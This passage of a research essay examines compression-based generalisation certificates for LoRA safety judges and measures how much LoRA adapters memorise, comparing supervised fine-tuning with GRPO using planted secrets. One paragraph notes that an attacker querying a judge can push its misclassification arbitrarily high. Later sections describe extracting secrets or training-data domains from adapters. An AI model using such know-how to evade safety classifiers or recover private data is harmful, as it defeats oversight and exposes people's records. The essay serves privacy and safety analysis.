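
The simplest alternative to all these methods is to keep some examples out of training and count the model's errors on them. For one model and $m$ held-out examples, the guarantee's penalty is $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, which doesn't depend on the size of the compressed update.

In the case with 3,000 examples, holding out about 130 would give the same 24% certificate if the error on them were also 15%, and the developer could train on the other 2,870. Held-out examples can also certify any model, including an ordinary LoRA adapter with a lower error. About 22 held-out examples would be enough to match the 576-bit file's 39% certificate.

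Lamb and colleagues made this comparison on their benchmarks, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. The compressed certificates were tighter when the held-out share was small, by up to 0.27 on Egida. But 1% of Egida is only eight examples, too few for a reliable test set. The held-out bounds became the tighter ones when the share reached about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

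The test results suggest a larger advantage for holding data out. The best LoRA adapter for the Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion weights misclassified 8.7% of the 196 examples in Egida's test set. After a correction for choosing among six LoRA settings, this result certifies an error of at most about 16%, while the LoRA-GT certificate for the same model is 36%. The comparison somewhat favors holding data out, because the 196 labels were in addition to the 792 used for training, but a developer with about 1,000 labels would still do better to hold out a fifth of them.

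Compression still has an advantage over a held-out set when labels are so scarce that training needs all of them, or when the developer wants to try an enormous number of models on the same data. A held-out set can also handle a few dozen candidates, which adds a few nats to the complexity term of its bound.

### When the data change

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. For a judge, the source includes the prompts, the model whose responses it classifies, that model's system prompt and its sampling settings. The BeaverTails certificates, for instance, cover responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and do not carry over to a newer model.

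A certificate can cover hard cases. Egida consists of attempted attacks, and the certificates for it are valid for further attacks of the same kind. They don't cover an attacker who adapts to the judge. Someone who can query the judge will look for responses it misclassifies and then send more of those, so the error can rise to any level without contradicting the certificate.

A limited change in the traffic can raise the error only by a limited amount. For example, if 10% of the traffic comes from a new source and the rest stays the same, the error rises by at most 10 percentage points, so the certified bound goes from 24% to 34%. But a developer rarely knows the size of a change in advance.

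Lamb and colleagues recommend recomputing the certificate when the data source changes, which takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new source. That would work, but the judge has not trained on this sample, so the ordinary held-out test bound also applies and is tighter. Compression therefore helps only with the first certificate, which is computed on the judge's training data.

The frozen model may also not be fully independent of the benchmark data. Lamb and colleagues know of no guardrail model that was trained on any of the four benchmarks, but all four are public, and the paper describes them as standard evaluation sets for these models. If a guardrail's developers used the same examples to choose between versions, the frozen model depends on them slightly, even if it was never trained on them.

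### Does a short file explain generalisation?

Lamb and colleagues see their certificates as giving insight into how simplicity leads to generalisation, because the certificates depend on file size as well as error. A held-out bound is the same for a file of 1,000 bits and a file of a million bits if their errors are equal, so it can't show what makes a model generalise.

An 80-bit file is too short for the judge to have memorised its examples. There are at most $2^{80}$ such files. If the 3,000 labels were random, the chance that any of those files would fit 85% of them is below $e^{-700}$. A low training error with so short a file must come from a real pattern or from knowledge the frozen model already had.

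A long adapter file does not imply a high test error, because the bound is only an upper limit. Ordinary LoRA adapters, with files of up to 28 million bits, had lower test errors than LoRA-GT for all five models on all four benchmarks. Lamb and colleagues also found that adapters whose lengths differ by a factor of a thousand get similar held-out bounds when their measured errors are similar. They present this as a weakness of held-out bounds, but it is at least as much a sign that file length has little to do with how well these adapters perform on new data. The close link between length and the certificate is not evidence against this, since length is a term in the certificate.

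A long file may also have a short description that nobody has found. The ideal prior would use the length of the shortest program that produces the update. No algorithm can compute this length in general, and a compressor gives only an upper limit on it. For example, a general-purpose compressor would encode a BBoxER update as 100,000 arbitrary numbers, although the list of answers that produces it takes only 150 bits.

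Testing what a model loses as it is compressed gives better evidence of a link between compression and generalisation than the certificates do, because the result does not depend on a formula that already contains the file size. Lotfi and colleagues compressed language models by increasing amounts and tested how well they recalled facts memorised from the training data and recognised structured patterns. Recall deteriorated faster, which fits the idea that memorised facts take many more bits to store than patterns do.

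## Random text and planted secrets: how many bits a LoRA adapter stores

When fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on ordinary text, part of the drop comes from learning general patterns and part from storing particular sentences. The loss alone does not show how much comes from each. *How much can language models memorize?* (2026) avoids this problem by training on random text, which has no patterns to learn.

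Suppose each training sequence has 64 tokens, and each token is an independent, uniform draw from a list of 2,048. A token then has 11 bits of entropy and a sequence has 704. A model that has never seen a sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it, however good it is at language. If a trained model encodes a training sequence $x$ in $\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$ bits, the memorised bits are

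$$m(x) = \max(0,\ 704 - \ell(x)).$$

The total over the training set, $M(D)$, rises as the set grows and then levels off, and the highest total is the model's capacity. *How much can language models memorize?* reports about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models trained from scratch. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they were full, and then stored less about individual examples as they began to generalise. (Excess description length, which is zero for random labels, leaves this kind of storage out.)

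Other experiments have found fewer than 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of a country, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to labels in another family of transformers and found about 0.8.

### From memorised bits to mutual information

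Memorised bits give a lower bound on the mutual information. Imagine someone who has the trained weights $w$ and wants to write down the $n$ training sequences. For each one, they use either the model's code or the plain 704-bit code, whichever is shorter, and add a one-bit flag to record the choice. The sequence then takes $1 + \min(\ell(x), 704) = 705 - m(x)$ bits. No code can beat the remaining entropy $H(D|w)$ on average, so

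$$H(D|w) \le n + H(D) - \mathbb{E}[M(D)],$$

and therefore

$$I(w;D) = H(D) - H(D|w) \ge \mathbb{E}[M(D)] - n.$$

(Mixing the two codes' probabilities half and half gives the same result without rounding code lengths to whole bits.)

For example, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter with 197,000 weights on 4,096 random sequences, and it memorised about 668,000 bits. Subtracting the flags leaves a lower bound of 664,000 bits. The two ceilings from the first section are much higher, at 2.9 million bits for the sequences and 6.3 million for the file, at 32 bits per weight. The true mutual information may well be 2.9 million bits, because deterministic training can give every dataset its own set of weights. The memorised bits include only information the model can use in its predictions.

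### What an adapter can hold

Tan and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-style model with 2.2 million weights on Wikipedia text, then attached adapters to it. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. The table gives memorised bits per trained weight after a short training run and after a long one.

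| What they trained | Trained weights | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
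| 190 trained prompt vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Short runs understate capacity by 14 to 34% for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Even at the end, each doubling of training time added 2 to 7%, so all of these values are lower bounds. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences the models had not seen and found less than 0.25 memorised bits per sequence.

An adapter's placement affects how much it can store. With nearly the same number of weights, the MLP adapter stored 51% more per weight than the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. This may be because an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state directly at the position where it predicts a token, while an attention adapter acts through averages over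 earlier positions.

Storage per weight also rose with rank. Total storage grew roughly as $r^{1.13}$, so a rank-16 adapter stored about 23 times as much as a rank-1 adapter.

Tan and colleagues found that an adapter can store data without the features that pretraining produces, even though it acts only through the frozen network. After 64,000 steps, a rank-16 adapter stored 2.80 bits per weight on the pretrained model and only 0.71 on a randomly initialised copy. The gap arose because the random copy's logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, were too small. The largest logit it could produce was about 3.8, with the other 2,047 near zero. The favoured token then has a probability of $e^{3.8}/(e^{3.8}+2{,}047) \approx 2\%$ and still takes about 5.5 of its 11 bits to encode, however well the adapter has learned it. When they added a single trainable number that multiplies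 all the logits to each network, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random copy and 2.96 on the pretrained model.

Pretraining therefore did not increase the amount of random text the adapter could store. It may even hinder storage, because a pretrained model starts with confident wrong predictions. Qwen2.5-0.5B initially encodes a 704-bit sequence in 1,068 bits, and the measure counts only reductions below 704 bits. On some datasets far larger than an adapter could hold, the adapter lowered the code length of every sequence but brought none below 704 bits, so the measured storage was zero.

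Tan and colleagues extrapolate their results to models that people actually use. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, the value they measured for rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, which is an eighth of its file size at 16 bits per weight. The estimate is rough because the largest model in their experiments had 1.5 billion weights, but the higher storage per weight at rank 16 in the small model suggests that it is more likely too low than too high.

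Eighty million bits is a lot compared with the information in most fine-tuning datasets. According to Thinking Machines, a language model's training text usually takes around 1 bit per token to encode. If the hospital from the first section has 5,000 reports of 500 tokens each, storing them word for word would take about 2.5 million bits, or 3% of the adapter's capacity, so the hospital can't rely on the adapter being too small to memorise them.

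### Phone books and facts

Studies that use LoRA as a memory for facts find lower limits. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on fictional phone books and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". Adapters with larger ranks could hold more, but at any fixed rank, performance fell once the adapter had too many items to store. Storage per weight peaked at low ranks, the opposite of what Tan and colleagues found.

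The two studies probably measured different limits. Back and colleagues used models with about 8 billion weights, ranks from 2 to 1,024, and 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of new facts. Even at 17 bits per token, 20,000 tokens contain only 340,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 6 million weights, which can store about 12 million bits at 2 bits per weight. So an adapter that fails on such a phone book still has room to store more, and the failure probably occurs because training did not put the facts into a form that the model could recall.

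Xu, Hong and colleagues provide evidence for this in *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026). After ordinary training on a phone book, a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B recalled 37.8% of the numbers exactly. When they concentrated the training on tokens that the model still gave a probability below one half, an adapter of the same size recalled 70.7%.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a fixed number of bits per weight more radically in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They trained one-layer transformers from scratch on up to 49,920 random facts, searching extensively for good training settings and making up to 40,000 passes over the data. The width needed to memorise $N$ facts perfectly grew only as $\log N$, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

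If a model answers all $N$ questions correctly, its weights must contain at least as much information as the $N$ random answers. In these experiments, the number of attention and MLP weights grew only as $(\log N)^2$. Each weight holds a limited number of bits at fixed precision, so these weights eventually become too few to hold all the answers. The remaining information has to be in the embedding table, which stores a trained vector for every entity and so grows with the number of entities. An ordinary LoRA adapter leaves that table frozen, so the exponential growth is not evidence that small adapters can hold enormous datasets.

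### What a task leaves behind

An adapter trained on a useful task stores far less than its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 three-digit additions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the given answers, with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each question (eight here) and receives a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for the others, but is never shown the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for that question.

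Nobody knows the entropy of the source for real tasks, so Tan and colleagues instead added up how many bits the adapter saved on the 2,000 training answers, relative to the base model, and subtracted the saving on 2,000 answers it had not seen. To correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets, they repeated the calculation for control adapters trained on other additions.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
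|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new additions | 93.5–96.0% | 94.0% |
| Extra bits saved on training answers | 215 | 113 |
| Same quantity for the controls | 22 | 55 |
| Difference | 193 | 57 |

The base model's accuracy was 77%. At about the same final accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored roughly three times as much about its particular examples. The ratio is imprecise because there were only three runs of each kind and the supervised controls had a standard deviation of 36 bits. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of the difference.

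Both amounts are tiny. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter could hold 4.4 million bits. The 193 bits are 0.004% of that and average about a tenth of a bit per example.

Apart from the correction for difficulty, the measure that gives these 193 bits is the generalisation gap in the loss times the number of examples. This product is also the difference between the regret and the excess description length. The 193 bits are not the mutual information $I(y;w\,|\,x)$, which is zero for addition, as it was for multiplication.

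### One bit per sampled answer

There is a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to store less. Thinking Machines gives it for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update for one sampled answer is the product of two things: $S$, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and the advantage $A$, a number that says how much better than average the answer scored. Let $R$ be the unknown reward function, which in this case is the answer key. Given the training history, the model produces its answer without access to $R$, so $S$ alone reveals nothing new about it. The data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information to it, then gives

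$$I(SA;R\,|\,\text{history}) \le I(A;R\,|\,S,\text{history}) \le H(A).$$

If the reward is either right or wrong, its entropy is at most 1 bit. In GRPO the advantage also depends on the other answers in the group, but a group of $k$ answers has $k$ binary rewards, so the limit is $k$ bits per question. Over all steps, the total is at most one bit per sampled answer. BBoxER's guarantee in the previous section comes from the same kind of count.

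Thinking Machines applies this to a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, so it should have more than enough capacity. In the experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Supervised learning, by contrast, can supply information with every token.

A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit on average, and most supply less. If a model is right 90% of the time, each reward supplies 0.47 bits on average. If it is right once in a million attempts, the average is about 0.00002 bits. Occasionally, a single reward is much more informative. If the model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 100, a reward showing that it was correct supplies $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, the full information content of that answer.

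The argument also covers only the answer key. The gradient $S$ depends on the text of the question, so the update can contain any amount of information about the questions. The one-bit limit therefore doesn't protect confidential customer queries that a company uses for reinforcement learning.

### Planted secrets

Tan and colleagues hid secrets in a training set to test what each method stores. The main task was to read a field from a fictional personnel record in the prompt, which requires no memorisation. A few records instead had a question about a code that appeared only in the training answer, such as "What is the code of user80400?" with the answer "49". The codes were random, so the memorised bits are well defined and the lower bound on mutual information applies. The table gives the average number of bits stored per secret after three passes over the data.

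| Secret | Copies in the training set | Bits in the secret | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 1 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 4 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 16 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning stored two-digit secrets with 16 or 64 copies almost completely, while GRPO did not store them at all. The supervised adapters held about 570 bits of the 36 eight-digit secrets. Subtracting the flags leaves at least 530 bits of mutual information.

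For the eight-digit secrets, the one-bit argument explains GRPO's result. With 16 copies, three passes and eight samples each time, the model makes 384 guesses at a secret with about 90 million possible values. The rewards for these guesses together supply around 0.0001 bits. Since the secret affects the weights only through the rewards, the weights contain almost no information about it, and no attack on them could recover it.

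The argument does not explain the two-digit secrets. The model made 1,536 guesses at each secret with 64 copies, and up to 10 were correct. One correct guess is enough to identify a two-digit code, so the rewards gave an ideal learner all the information it would need. Yet the code length fell by only 0.48 bits even for the secret guessed correctly 10 times. The average for secrets with 64 copies fell from 9.1 bits to 8.9, still above the 6.6 bits for a random guess among the possible codes. GRPO failed here because its updates made little use of the information, and longer training or a higher learning rate might change that.

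In the addition task, the model already produced the right answer in most of its samples, so GRPO repeatedly rewarded the same training answers and stored some of them. This is well within the limit, since 48,000 sampled answers can supply up to 48,000 bits. GRPO seems unlikely to store answers that the model would hardly ever produce by itself, which include most private facts.

### Thirteen weights

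If reinforcement learning needs so few bits, a very small update should be enough. To test this, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, the method used for the 80-bit safety judges, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems, varying the number of trained weights.

| Trained weights | GRPO | Supervised |
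|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit weights take up 208 bits (26 bytes). The training set has about 7,500 problems, so the update can hold at most about 0.03 bits per problem. The mutual-information bound then limits the expected gap between training and test accuracy to just under 10 percentage points. The model can't have learned arithmetic from 208 bits, and Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

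Much of the original 15-point gain may come from details of the prompt or the answer format. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, a value they took from another paper. Training 13 weights adds only 3 or 4 points to that baseline. Across six mathematics benchmarks in the second set, training 13 weights raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

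The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the update partly retrieves what the model had already memorised. All of their tests were in mathematics.

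Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning did worse with the same 208 bits because it has to treat every token of an example solution as equally important, including wording unrelated to correctness, while a reward depends only on success. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is already a few bits away. The planted secrets fit that condition well. But the comparison by Morris and colleagues changes both the training method and the source of the solutions, because the supervised model copied solutions from the dataset while the other learned from its own. The essay states that training a model to copy its own successful answers is also less effective, but reports no measurements.

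Small updates of this kind can support useful guarantees. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first train a large adapter, the teacher, by reinforcement learning. They then train a TinyLoRA student to imitate it token by token, and round the student's few weights. The bound counts only the bits in the student's file, however much the teacher memorised. They treat the randomness in a language model's answers as noise drawn in advance, so each answer is a fixed function of the question, the noise and the file. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned model's.

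### What an outsider can extract

Someone who obtains an adapter may recover more or less than it has memorised. Greedy decoding, a common way to extract text from a model, always picks the most probable next token. Xu and colleagues point out that it is therefore certain to pick the correct token if the model gives that token a probability above one half.

A random sequence of 64 tokens, at 11 bits each, contains 704 bits. If a model gives every correct token a probability just above one half, it has memorised about 640 bits, and greedy decoding reproduces the sequence perfectly. If it gives 63 of the correct tokens a probability of one and guesses uniformly at the other, it has memorised 693 bits, but greedy decoding will almost certainly go wrong at that token and may then get the rest wrong too. Xu and colleagues found such tokens in their tests on random text, where a single position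 accounted for 28% of first errors and some adapters reproduced almost nothing correctly despite a very low average loss.

After supervised fine-tuning on four copies, an average eight-digit secret had 7.5 bits left to guess, which is a probability of about 1 in 180. An attacker who sampled a few hundred answers to the right question, instead of using greedy decoding, would probably see the secret.

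Other attacks infer general facts about the data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 public datasets from five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing). A simple classifier was then tested on identifying the domain of an adapter whose dataset was held out from the classifier's training. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

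| What the classifier used | Domain of an unfamiliar dataset | Which of the 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 42% | 100% |
| Internal activations on 200 neutral prompts | 61% | 100% |
| Generated answers to the same prompts | 64% | 94% |

The right-hand column is an easier test, because the classifier's training set included another adapter trained on the same data. Rane repeated the test with new samples from each dataset, mostly with little overlap, and accuracy stayed at 98% or above, so the classifier must have recognised the type of text rather than individual examples.

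The weights gave the worst results for the domain, although they determine the activations and the answers and so contain at least as much information. Rane reduced each adapter to 48 numbers, such as the sizes of its matrices, and discarded the directions of the changes. With only 18 datasets, the 42% is statistically compatible with chance. Another method of reading the weights could well do better. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* also finds that the weights capture information about the fine-tuning data, and *W2T* warns that tools of this kind could allow large-scale profiling of other people's adapters.

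It takes only 2.3 bits to identify which of five domains an adapter was trained on, and 4.2 bits to identify which of 18 datasets, far less than any of these adapters can hold. A hospital may mind if someone can tell from an adapter that it was trained on psychiatric records, even if no record can be recovered.

Memorised bits are a lower bound on what the weights contain, so a low value does not prove that an adapter is safe to publish. Tan and colleagues say they measure what an adapter stores, not what a particular attacker can extract. A guarantee needs an upper bound, such as the file size or the number of rewards. No attack can extract more than 208 bits about the training data from the 26-byte update, but that would still be enough to encode seven of the eight-digit secrets.
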